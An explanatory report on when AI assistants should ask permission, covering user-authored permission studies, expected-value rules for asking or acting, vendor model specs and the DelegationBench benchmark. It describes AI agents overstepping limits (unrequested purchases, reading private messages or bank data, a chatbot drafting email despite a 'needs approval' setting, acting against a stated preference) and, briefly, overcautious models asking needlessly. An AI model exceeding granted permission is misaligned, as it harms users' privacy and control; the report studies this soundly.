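People who can't attend to every action could decide in advance, while they are paying attention, what the assistant may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride. Yan counts the other 7, which went beyond the tasks, as overreach.

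Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let 8 run and passed the other 10, including all 7 overreach actions, to the 44 participants. In the third, the remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

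People who wrote their own rules blocked only 40% of the assistant's unwanted actions, compared with 60% for people who answered every prompt and 54% for people with automatic review. After adjustment, the rule-writers were 20.1 percentage points behind those who answered every prompt (interval 8.1 to 32.1). The assistant completed nearly all of the required actions under every design. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

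The explanation is that most of the rules people wrote told the assistant to ask. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The assistant therefore prompted the user about most of the overreach, and the user usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions it carried out in this group, participants had approved 133 on the day, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

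| Overreach action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved after automatic review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
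| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never" for that kind of action, so the others were probably more permissive. But this can't explain the whole result, because the assistant read the bank transactions of 49% of all the rule-writers (17 of 35), ten of whom had ruled out any access to private information, compared with 35% of the people who had no rules. The rules themselves did little damage. If the rule-writers had answered their prompts as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group blocked.

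Why they said yes more often is unclear. They may have assumed that the rules had already caught the risky cases and that the rest were fairly safe. Fatigue is a poor explanation, because they saw fewer prompts than the people who answered every one.

### Stating a preference and committing to it

Yan describes the result as a gap between preference and commitment. Someone who picks "ask" has stated a preference for deciding later, so her protection depends entirely on how she answers then, perhaps in the middle of something else. "Never" is a commitment because it holds even when she is busy or the offer looks tempting.

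Participants' rules and approvals often didn't match their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, each participant judged two examples from every category. In 22 cases, a rule-writer answered "automatically" to both examples in a category, or "never" to both, and then had the chance to make that answer a rule. They did so in 11 of those cases. During the simulated day, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts about a kind of overreach to which they had earlier said "never".

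"Ask" was often a reasonable choice. The categories were broad, and "never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport. In 66 cases, participants gave different answers to the two examples, and 53 of these became "ask" rules. The choice is harder to defend for private information, where 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule there would not have blocked any required action, but participants couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

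Also, some of these actions may not be overreach. Yan's label means that an action went beyond the assigned task, not that it went beyond what the user permits. A participant who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" and presses "Allow" has specifically consented to it, and may want the insurance. The 24 approvals that contradict an earlier "never" look more like lapses, but some of them could be changes of mind. So the study is a better measure of how many extra actions each design lets through than of how many of those actions users would regret.

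The study has other limits, most of which Yan acknowledges. The groups were small, and no real money or messages were at stake. Yan assigned participants at random at first but later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Excluding the later recruits widens the gap to 25 points but leaves only 16 rule-writers. The difference between rules and automatic review is no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

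The automatic review in this study was also weaker than it needed to be, because the model flagged all 7 overreach actions but referred them to the user, who approved 46% of them. A reviewer that blocked the actions it flagged, as Claude Code's does, would have stopped all 7. It would also have blocked three required actions that the model had referred to the user, including the ride to the airport.

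### Learning permissions from past choices

A system could also write the rules itself by watching what the user does. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant. Participants decided whether it could share particular pieces of data with particular tools, choosing from "always", "just this once", "not this time" and "never". They chose "always" 56% of the time for entertainment, compared with 22% for finance.

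Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a person's choices from their earlier ones and from those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% when it left out the cases in which it was less confident. Without any history for the person, its accuracy was 66.9%, and adding their decisions on one to four earlier requests raised that by 10.8 points. At 85.1% accuracy, Priya's assistant would misjudge nearly one of her six daily actions, or fewer if it asked her about the doubtful ones.

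But "right" here means that the model matched what people chose, and people often choose badly. All but 3% of participants at some point shared data that the task didn't need. When they mistakenly thought a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that imitates them will overshare too. The problem is worse when people have stopped reading the prompts. On Claude Code's permission prompts, a predictor that always predicted approval would agree with users 97% of the time and never block anything. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a system shouldn't treat them as a settled preference.

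*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system for comparing six permission assistant designs with simulated users. User input significantly improved privacy and security, and AI help reduced the effort of giving it, but no design was best everywhere. One design turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that in the simulations a rule that suited one case could fail in a later one. Simulated users get tired only in the ways researchers program, so the designs could rank differently with real users.

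As a compromise, Yan suggests that the system detect a pattern and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. After Priya has approved four replies to the plumber, her assistant might ask whether it may always confirm appointments with him. It would treat her answer, rather than her earlier approvals, as permission.

### What the products let users decide

Few products offered anything so fine-grained in mid-2026. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. None of the 21 proposals fully combined little effort for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment. Only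 six of them clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

In one test, Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's email permission to "Needs approval", and Claude created a draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to make Claude ask every time. Writing a draft is harmless, and Priya would probably not want to be asked about it. But she has less control than she believes if her standing rule to ask first sometimes lets the software decide whether an action matters enough to ask about.

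Some of these findings are already out of date because products change quickly. In June, ChatGPT asked about every action that its permissions covered and offered no way to approve any in advance. By late 2026 it had the four-level menu Priya chose from. She now gets many fewer questions, but the menu moves her towards the other extreme, because OpenAI decides which actions count as low-risk.

### Less harm or more say

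Automatic review currently has the best evidence for limiting harmful actions, at least for programming. Unlike people, it doesn't get worse as the number of prompts grows, and it catches most of what they miss when tired. But counting harms doesn't measure whether users made their own decisions. If Priya's assistant accepts the dinner invitation and she has a lovely evening, no harm is counted, even though she never got to answer her friend herself.

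Approval prompts are supposed to protect users' say over what an assistant does, but they do so only while users read them. A reflexive click looks the same in the records as a considered one, so when something goes wrong, the company can point out that the user approved it. Users can also feel in control when a design protects them poorly. Yan's participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that let through the most overreach.

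If Priya writes a firm rule, such as "never read my private messages", she both makes the decision herself and keeps it from depending on how tired she is on the day. But a firm rule doesn't allow exceptions, and the "never" rules in Yan's study also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. Firm rules therefore suit the few things she is sure about, and an assistant will meet many other cases.

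Some of those cases depend on facts that no reviewer has. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and possibly only the user knows which. It is worth asking Priya about that email, and she is more likely to read the question properly if the assistant hasn't already asked her about forty reminders.

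## How can an assistant work out when and how to ask?

An assistant that asks only when it needs to must work out which acts call for a question. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, and researchers still build on it. He illustrated the rule with LookOut, a program that ran alongside Microsoft's email software. Whenever a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was high, it opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit. If it was in between, LookOut asked her, and if she was too busy to answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

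The rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. The probability thresholds at which LookOut should switch from doing nothing to asking, and from asking to acting, depend on the circumstances. An unwanted appointment window annoys people more when they are absorbed in something else, so LookOut should be more certain before it acts. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, so LookOut can act with less certainty. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

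### What a question is worth

Suppose Priya's assistant is considering a single act, and let:

- *p* be the probability that she wants it;
- *B* be the gain if she does;
- *L* be the loss if she doesn't;
- *c* be the cost of asking her, including the interruption;
- *q* be the chance that she stops an act she doesn't want when the assistant asks about it.

Count doing nothing as zero, and assume for now that she always approves an act she wants. The three options then have these expected values:

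| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Act | *pB* − (1−*p*)*L* |
| Ask | *pB* − (1−*p*)(1−*q*)*L* − *c* |

The wanted acts go ahead whether or not the assistant asks first, so *pB* cancels out when we compare the two options. Asking prevents a share *q* of the unwanted acts, which reduces the expected loss by *q*(1−*p*)*L*, but it adds a burden *c*. Acting without asking is better only when *c* is greater than *q*(1−*p*)*L*.

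Asking is better than doing nothing only when *pB* − (1−*p*)(1−*q*)*L* is greater than *c*. Acting is better than doing nothing only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*B*+*L*), which is Horvitz's threshold for a program that can't ask.

We can apply this to Priya's case with the invented numbers below, where the dollars stand for trouble as well as money. I set *q* at 75%, about the share of unsafe actions that volunteers stopped when Hossain and colleagues gave them the clearest prompt.

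| | Move the reminder | Renew the insurance | Cancel the subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance she wants it (*p*) | 95% | 80% | 70% |
| Gain if she does (*B*) | $1 | $60 | $60 |
| Loss if she doesn't (*L*) | $1 | $150 | $200 |
| Cost of asking (*c*) | $0.50 | $2 | $0.50 |
| Value of acting | $0.90 | $18 | −$18 |
| Value of asking | $0.44 | $38.50 | $26.50 |
| Best option | Act | Ask | Ask |

The $60 for the subscription is five months at $12 a month, assuming Priya would otherwise take that long to cancel it. Five months is close to the average in the study of replaced payment cards. The $200 is for losing an old price or some photographs. Asking about the insurance costs more than asking the other questions because she has to read the terms.

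Asking about the reminder would cost Priya 50 cents and save her about 4 cents on average. With these stakes, asking about the reminder is never the best option, however unsure the assistant is. Asking about the subscription is best whenever the assistant is between 46% and 99.7% sure that she wants to cancel. An assistant therefore can't decide whether to ask from its confidence alone, because at 95% it should go ahead with the reminder but ask before cancelling the subscription.

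The insurance example shows why asking has to be one of the options. Renewing without asking has a positive expected value, so an assistant that compared only acting and doing nothing would renew and miss the $20.50 that asking adds.

The sum leaves out two things. People refuse some acts they want, as Hossain's volunteers did with 8–14% of the safe actions, so asking loses a little of the gain too. Doing nothing can also be worth more than zero, because the assistant can act later. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research in this area, calls this the option value of waiting. If the dinner invitation arrives at noon, Priya may well answer it herself by six, and then the assistant needn't ask. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also adds monitoring, waiting and escalating to Horvitz's options.

 

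Tang and colleagues add that a question provides no useful information if no answer would change what the assistant does, though asking may still be polite.

### When people stop reading the questions

The chance that Priya stops an unwanted act, *q*, depends on whether she reads the question. If *q* for the subscription falls to 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the value of asking drops from $26.50 to about −$10. Acting is still worth −$18, so the best option is now to leave the subscription alone.

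Even if people approve everything, that doesn't by itself justify acting without asking. Inattention makes questions less useful, but it doesn't make unwanted acts any less harmful. Asking about the subscription becomes worse than doing nothing once *q* is below about 31%, but it stays better than acting without asking until *q* is below 1%. A company that removes its prompts needs other evidence that acting is safe, such as tests of an automatic reviewer that catches what users miss.

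Each question can also make the others less effective. Suppose that asking about the reminder makes Priya slightly more tired, so that *q* falls by one percentage point for both the insurance and the subscription. The expected loss then rises by 30 cents on the insurance and 60 cents on the subscription. The total of 90 cents is more than the 50 cents the reminder question cost her directly. An assistant that judges each question separately will therefore ask too many questions.

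### What an undo period changes

An undo period lowers *L*, because Priya can reverse some unwanted acts before they do much harm. Suppose the subscription company keeps her old price and her photographs for 30 days after a cancellation, and the assistant tells her about it the same day. If she would catch and reverse 80% of unwanted cancellations, the average loss from one falls from $200 to $40, ignoring the minute it takes to reverse. Acting is then worth $30 instead of −$18, which is slightly more than asking was worth without the undo period.

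But this works only if she reads the report. If she catches only 20% of unwanted cancellations, acting is worth −$6, and it beats doing nothing only if she catches at least 30%. A user who clicks through questions may not read reports either, so an undo period doesn't solve approval fatigue.

Some acts also can't be reversed, even if the assistant offers an "Undo" button. The assistant can hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, which gives Priya a chance to stop it, but once the plumber has read the email, the assistant can't undo that. Users may struggle to find out which acts they can take back. Of the 63 public papers and documents that Shi and DiFranzo audited, only two clearly showed how to recover from an agent's mistakes.

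### Why the sum can't replace permission

Suppose Priya has never let her assistant read her private messages. The assistant infers that they probably contain a few promises she has forgotten, and it is 90% sure that she would be glad to have them found. If the gain is $20 when she is glad and the loss is $50 when she isn't, reading the messages has an expected value of $13. Reading them would still be overreach, because she didn't permit it.

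Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a separate test. They write that "Authorization cannot be only a soft penalty" that a large enough benefit outweighs. Their model keeps a ledger of what the user has permitted, for what purpose and until when, separate from the system's guesses about what the user wants. Only a verified consent, change of scope or withdrawal alters the ledger. If Priya accepts ten suggestions in a row, the assistant may become surer about her tastes, but it gains no new permission.

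This gives a rule with two stages:

1. Does her permission cover the act? The five-step test from agency law answers this.
2. If it does, is a check-in worth its cost?

When the permission doesn't cover an act, the assistant can only ask or do nothing. So it may ask Priya whether she would like it to look through her messages for forgotten promises, if the question is worth her time.

Passing the first stage doesn't mean the assistant should go ahead. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) gives the example of someone authorised to edit a support ticket who closes it without the current approval that closing needs. Tang and colleagues also rule out any act whose chance of causing severe harm is above a fixed limit, however good its expected outcome. If there were a 2% chance that cancelling a subscription would destroy Priya's only copies of her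 photographs, a 1% limit would stop the assistant from cancelling it, even with her general permission.

A well-worded permission also affects the second stage, because it is evidence of what the user wants. Priya's written rule allowing the assistant to renew her home insurance for under $350 might raise the chance that she wants a $340 renewal from 80% to 99%. Asking would then save her about $1.13 on average but cost $2, so the assistant should renew and tell her afterwards.

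### The case for a single sum

Much of the research on proactive assistants has no separate test for permission. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026), a survey of intervention timing, organises the field around the rule that an assistant should intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected burden of interrupting. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) summarises Horvitz in a formula that subtracts the burden of interruption from the expected usefulness. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) weighs false alarms against missed chances to help. These papers mostly cover when a system should speak up, and a suggestion usually needs less permission than a payment, but an assistant that spends money could use the same rule.

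There is a serious argument for including permission in *L*. Ignoring people's permissions is bad because it exposes their secrets and loses their trust, so we could estimate those harms and add them to *L*. We would then need no special rule for permission, and the assistant would handle emergencies sensibly. If a pipe burst while Priya was on a plane, it would call a plumber because the benefit would be so large. An assistant that strictly followed the two-stage rule would send her a question and leave the water running.

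However, Priya can lose trust in the assistant only if she finds out what it did. If lost trust were the main harm, the calculation would favour reading her messages secretly over reading them openly, even though secret reading is worse. The calculation also depends on the assistant's own estimates, and the company that makes its software may gain when Priya delegates more. Requiring her permission protects her when those estimates are wrong.

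An assistant can be wrong even when it is good at judging its own uncertainty. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2025) points out that a system can assign sensible probabilities to everything it has considered and still have left out what matters. Priya's assistant might be 90% sure that she would welcome a search of her messages without having considered that her sister writes to her about depression. The paper also draws on research about initiative at work. Employees' initiative tends to help where they have discretion and can correct their mistakes, but outside those limits it tends to cause conflict, even when they mean well.

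The burst pipe is a real drawback of the two-stage rule. Priya can mostly avoid it by giving permission in advance, for instance to spend up to $300 on stopping damage to her home when she can't be reached. If she hasn't, the assistant may be justified in calling the plumber anyway, as a doctor may be justified in treating an unconscious patient. That is a reason to allow a narrow exception for emergencies, but not to make the assistant's access to her messages depend on a $13 gain.

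### Choosing the moment

How much a question burdens the user depends heavily on when it arrives, though this report has so far treated that burden as small and fixed. An argues that between 1999 and 2017 researchers developed rigorous ways to measure the burden of interruptions, but no assistant at the time could make much use of them. Developers who have built capable agents since 2024 have rediscovered only parts of what those researchers found.

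Much of the disruption comes after the question. According to Bui and Evangelopoulos, programmers take 10–15 minutes to recover from an interruption when fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes when working on security or a system's overall design. At $30 an hour, ten lost minutes cost $5, ten times the 50 cents in Priya's examples. Interruptions can also add stress and effort, even when people finish the work faster, according to research cited in *Souffleur* (2026).

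Assistants can make interruptions less disruptive by waiting for a break in the user's activity. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when an assistant in a car should talk, notes that interruptions in the middle of an activity can cause more errors, annoyance and anxiety than those between activities. Bui and Evangelopoulos describe a two-month study in which delaying an assistant's code suggestions raised the share that programmers accepted from 4.9% to 18.6%. Horvitz had similarly found that LookOut's users wanted the program to wait longer before offering help when a message was long.

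Waiting too long is also a mistake. *Time and Space* (2026) proposes that an assistant should send a reminder only if the deadline is near, the matter is still open, and the benefit of acting outweighs the interruption. These conditions suit Priya's insurance. A question six months before the renewal is useless because the insurer hasn't quoted a price, and one on the last evening leaves her no time to compare. If she renews the policy herself first, the assistant should drop the question.

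As of May 2026, Bui and Evangelopoulos had found no deployed programming agent whose public documents described calculating how disruptive an interruption would be. The agents had many ways to start work unprompted but showed little sign of judging when to present that work to anyone.

### Five forms of check-in

The assistant also has to choose how to check in with Priya. Asking before each action is the most familiar way, but it isn't always the best.

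| Form | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before each act | Rare acts that are costly or hard to reverse | Interrupts most often, so attention falls |
| Approve a plan | Jobs with several connected steps | The assistant may depart from the plan later |
| Batch the proposals | Unrelated acts that can wait a few hours | She may approve the whole list at a glance |
| Prepare without applying | Work that is mostly preparation, such as a draft | A finished draft is easy to accept without much thought |
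| Act and report, with an undo period | Cheap acts that she has permitted and can really reverse | Fails if she doesn't read the report |

A plan gives Priya context that a single request lacks, and it reaches her early, when her answer can still change the direction of the work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested when agents on long tasks benefit from getting missing information. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through. Clarifying the inputs, the material the agent had to work with, stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, asking for any clarification gave worse results than never asking.

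The result from Gulati and colleagues suggests how to divide up the questions in a long job, although they measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether users had agreed to them. If Priya's assistant is looking for new home insurance, it should ask at the start whether she wants a lower price or better cover. It can ask later for the date of her last claim. It still has to check the final policy with her before buying it, unless she has already permitted that purchase, because a late question can prevent overreach even when it does little for the quality of the work.

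Batching works best when the proposals have similar stakes. If Priya gets a list of eleven trivial changes and one insurance policy, she may approve all twelve together. The assistant can put the policy first, with its own button, and list the trivial changes in a report that needs no answer. An urgent question shouldn't wait for the batch.

Preparing an action without applying it is useful because the assistant can do the work and leave the decision to the user. The assistant can draft the reply to the plumber while Priya is in a meeting, and she can read it whenever she likes. But preparation still needs permission if it involves reading something private. Tang and colleagues also warn that offering people drafts and suggestions can steer their choices or make them rely on the system too much.

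### How people react to a misjudged intervention

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with three levels. An agent *prepares* when it gathers or organises material without showing it or changing anything. It *suggests* when it presents help for the user to review, and it *executes* when it acts without further confirmation. The researchers built PROACTIVITY-GYM, a simulated environment for testing how well agents choose among these levels over several days. Claude Opus 5 had the best average score for doing useful work, 65.1 out of 100, but it chose the simulated user's preferred level only 52.4% of the time.

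They also asked 30 people, mostly students, to read stories about agents and imagine being the user. One story closely resembles Priya's reminder. A user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session or a reminder to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks first. On day 4 it adds a 15-minute session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it did. The session doesn't clash with anything, and the user can delete it at any time.

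Across four such stories, all with correct results, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped following the user's preference, but rose by only 1.27 points when an agent started following it again. In stories where the agent made one misjudgment and then behaved well again, average trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the agent's last decision as highly appropriate.

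The calendar entry was worth making if only its direct effects count. Someone who prefers a single sum could reply that *L* should include the lost trust, which the study shows can be a large part of *L*. But the assistant can't estimate the lost trust without first checking what the user had permitted, and the single sum was supposed to make that check unnecessary.

Some agents in the study kept asking after the user had told them to go ahead, and trust fell then too. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice". Still, participants were more forgiving of needless questions than of missing ones. When the user required approval, they chose an agent that asked but made small mistakes over an otherwise flawless one that didn't ask in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had fully delegated the task, they chose an agent that went ahead but made small mistakes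 over an otherwise flawless one that asked needlessly in only 15%. If Priya's assistant can't tell whether she wants to be asked, asking once is safer than not asking.

Participants also liked agents that worked while they were away. They would accept overnight work in 97.8% of cases, even if they had to correct it in the morning, but would accept correct help that competed with their current task in only 26.7%. The comparison somewhat favored overnight work, because the immediate help used up computing power or an AI allowance that the current task needed. When the immediate help required only ten minutes of review and threatened no deadline, 64.4% still preferred to have it done overnight. One participant who didn't said that overnight work can go wrong with nobody there to correct it.

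The participants were reacting to stories, and all of them already used language models regularly. The users in the stories stated their preferences plainly, some of them twice, whereas Priya has only clicked "Allow low-risk actions". An assistant that honestly misreads that setting might lose less trust than one that ignores a direct instruction. The study still supports preparing work overnight and presenting it in the morning, as long as the assistant leaves decisions that need Priya until she is awake.

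### A day under three regimes

Suppose all six of Priya's possible actions come up on the first day she uses the assistant. The table extends the earlier figures to the other three actions, again with invented numbers.

| Act | Chance she doesn't want it | Loss if she doesn't | Expected loss if the assistant just acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the reminder | 5% | $1 | $0.05 |
| Draft the reply to the plumber | 10% | $0.50 | $0.05 |
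| Accept the dinner invitation | 20% | $40 | $8 |
| Renew the insurance | 20% | $150 | $30 |
| Cancel the subscription | 30% | $200 | $60 |
| Read the bank transactions | 40% | $50 | $20 |

Under the first regime, the assistant asks about each act as it comes up, and Priya stops 60% of the acts she doesn't want, as did Yan's participants who answered every prompt. Under the second, the assistant never asks.

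Under the third, the assistant follows the two-stage rule. "Allow low-risk actions" covers the reminder and the draft, and neither is worth a question, so it does both. The other four acts need her permission. It asks about the bank transactions at breakfast, because it needs them to find the subscription, and asks about the dinner, the insurance and the subscription in one message at six o'clock. She reads these questions more carefully and stops 75% of the acts she doesn't want.

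| Regime | Questions | Interruptions | Expected loss from unwanted acts | Cost of answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 6 | 6 | $47.24 | $4.50 | $51.74 |
| Ask about nothing | 0 | 0 | $118.10 | $0 | $118.10 |
| Two-stage rule | 4 | 2 | $29.60 | $3.50 | $33.10 |

Never asking is by far the worst option. Even if Priya stopped only 13.6% of the unwanted acts, asking about everything would cost her about $107, which is less than never asking would cost. On similar guesses, the acts she wants are worth about $113 to her, so an assistant that never asked would leave her slightly worse off than having no assistant.

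The two-stage rule's lead over asking about everything is less certain, because it depends mostly on the assumption that she reads four questions more carefully than six. If she stopped 60% of unwanted acts either way, the totals would be nearly equal, at $50.80 and $51.74. Timing would then matter more. If each of the six scattered questions also disrupted her concentration for ten minutes, asking about everything would cost another $30, while the messages at breakfast and at six o'clock might interrupt very little.

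The $50 loss assigned to reading Priya's bank transactions is the least reliable figure in the table. She might put the loss at nothing or at a thousand dollars, depending on what she has been paying for, and the assistant can't find out without reading the transactions, which she may object to. It therefore has to ask her before reading them, whatever the result of the calculation.

The assistant should need to ask her less on later days. If she allows the bank search for a year, it won't need to ask about that again tomorrow. Her insurance also won't be due for another twelve months. Most evenings, the six o'clock message might contain one invitation and a line listing the reminders the assistant moved.

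## What are current models told to do, and do they do it?

A good rule for when to ask is useful only if the language model inside Priya's assistant follows it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents about how their models should behave, and researchers have begun to measure whether models stay within what a user has permitted.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It has few fixed rules and mostly gives reasons for acting in certain ways. Anthropic points out that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as sending a question and getting on with other work, or making choices that somebody can easily see and reverse. Anthropic wants special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth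 the delay. It also expects Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. In terms of Horvitz's sum, Anthropic wants Claude to keep the disruption from asking small and to accept it when the possible loss is large.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* had already said that when an instruction is vague, the model's job is to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

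The Spec ranks instructions by authority. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, nobody can override the "root" rules. Below them come instructions from OpenAI, from the developer of an app and from the user, and then guidelines that context can override. Text that a model reads in an email or on a website has no authority by default. Priya's message to a friend about loving dinner parties therefore can't authorise anything, and the same is true under agency law. Under that version, models should also take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They should work within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which includes the acceptable side effects and when to pause for approval.

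Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but one change matters for standing consent. OpenAI moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now override it, but only explicitly. Similarly, an agent under a power of attorney has certain powers only if the document names them. Priya could waive the principle in a sentence, but choosing "Allow low-risk actions" probably doesn't waive it, because that option doesn't mention side effects.

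Mowshowitz reports that under the new Spec, GPT should also check with the user when it sees a new opportunity she might want or expects that she wouldn't endorse her own request on reflection. It may predict what she would eventually decide, but it must not treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". Philosophers raise the same objection to hypothetical consent. GPT also may not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. If Priya has refused to let it read her bank transactions, it can't have a sub-agent read them.

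Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude might accept the dinner invitation for Priya and tell her afterwards, since accepting destroys nothing and she could still back out. It might equally conclude that nobody had authorised it to answer her friends. GPT has a clearer instruction to check with her, since the dinner is an opportunity she might want. But it could also decide that she had already answered the question with her menu setting. Both companies seem to leave the model to judge whether a general setting counts as a request for a particular act.

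Neither company can assume that its models will comply. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

### When nobody requested the act

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model had to choose between acting, asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"), asking for a missing fact ("Which of the two reports do you mean?") and refusing. In the 12 scenarios that deliberately left out a fact, all ten models asked for it every time, but they were much less reliable about asking for permission.

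The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios, with each pair meant to differ in only one feature. There are 12 pairs for each of four features: scope, stakes, reversibility and visibility. In one scope pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 p.m. The user has either asked for exactly that or asked the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report what it finds. Each model judged every scenario five times, and three computer science students labelled the same scenarios without seeing the models' answers.

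| What changes within the pair | Fall in models' rate of acting | Fall in scenarios where most annotators would act |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for something narrower | 78 to 100 points | 8 points |
| A mistake costs more | 0 to 65 points | 10 points |
| Nobody can undo the act | 17 to 63 points | 10 points |
| Other people will see the result | Between a 17-point fall and a 2-point rise | No change |

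Scope, meaning whether the user had requested the act, had by far the largest effect on the models but affected the annotators much less. Without a request, the share of individual annotator votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, and most annotators would still have acted in 8 of the 12 cases.

A proactive assistant constantly has to decide whether to act without a specific request. If its model treats every unrequested act as forbidden, it will ask Priya about every reminder. The company can prevent this by telling the model that her standing permission counts as a request for certain acts, but it must then specify which acts, because her menu setting doesn't.

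The annotators' votes suggest that people may welcome more unrequested help than models are inclined to give, but I wouldn't conclude that the models are too strict. A user who asks for a report on her conflicts hasn't asked for a meeting to be moved, and moving one isn't incidental to reporting on it, so the test from agency law supports the models here. The annotators may have been judging whether the user would be pleased, not whether she had given permission. Moving Project Sync would also change the afternoon for the other people in it.

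Models were also less strict in some of the benchmark's eight borderline scenarios, which are closer to Priya's case. In one about managing a calendar, they acted in 94% of trials, although most annotators would have asked. Most annotators would also have asked in two scenarios about trimming subscriptions, but the models acted in 58% of trials on one and 6% on the other. A user who asked an assistant to trim her subscriptions would find it hard to predict whether it would check with her first.

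Whether other people would see the result made little difference to what the models did. The scenarios may simply have been too mild to call for a question, since most annotators would have acted in every visibility scenario. Ignoring visibility in general would be worrying, because an audience is much of the difference between accepting a dinner invitation and moving a reminder.

A later review also cast doubt on the results for stakes and reversibility. It found that 13 of those 24 pairs changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. When Pochampally left those pairs out, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 41.7 points to 12.0, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 65 to 100. The results for each feature also come from only three families of similar scenarios.

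The human labels are also a limited guide. They came from three technically trained students, who don't represent the public and agreed with each other only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose.

A single agreement score could mislead even with better labels. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for certain risk words and for phrases suggesting that a fact is missing. It matched the annotators' majority on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher share than for eight of the ten models, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after looking at the benchmark, so the comparison with the models isn't fair, but the result still shows that software can score well while ignoring most of the differences that matter to a user. The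 wording of the question also affected how often models chose to act. Across five supposedly equivalent formats for the same decision, the shift ranged from 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

### Judging an act and doing it

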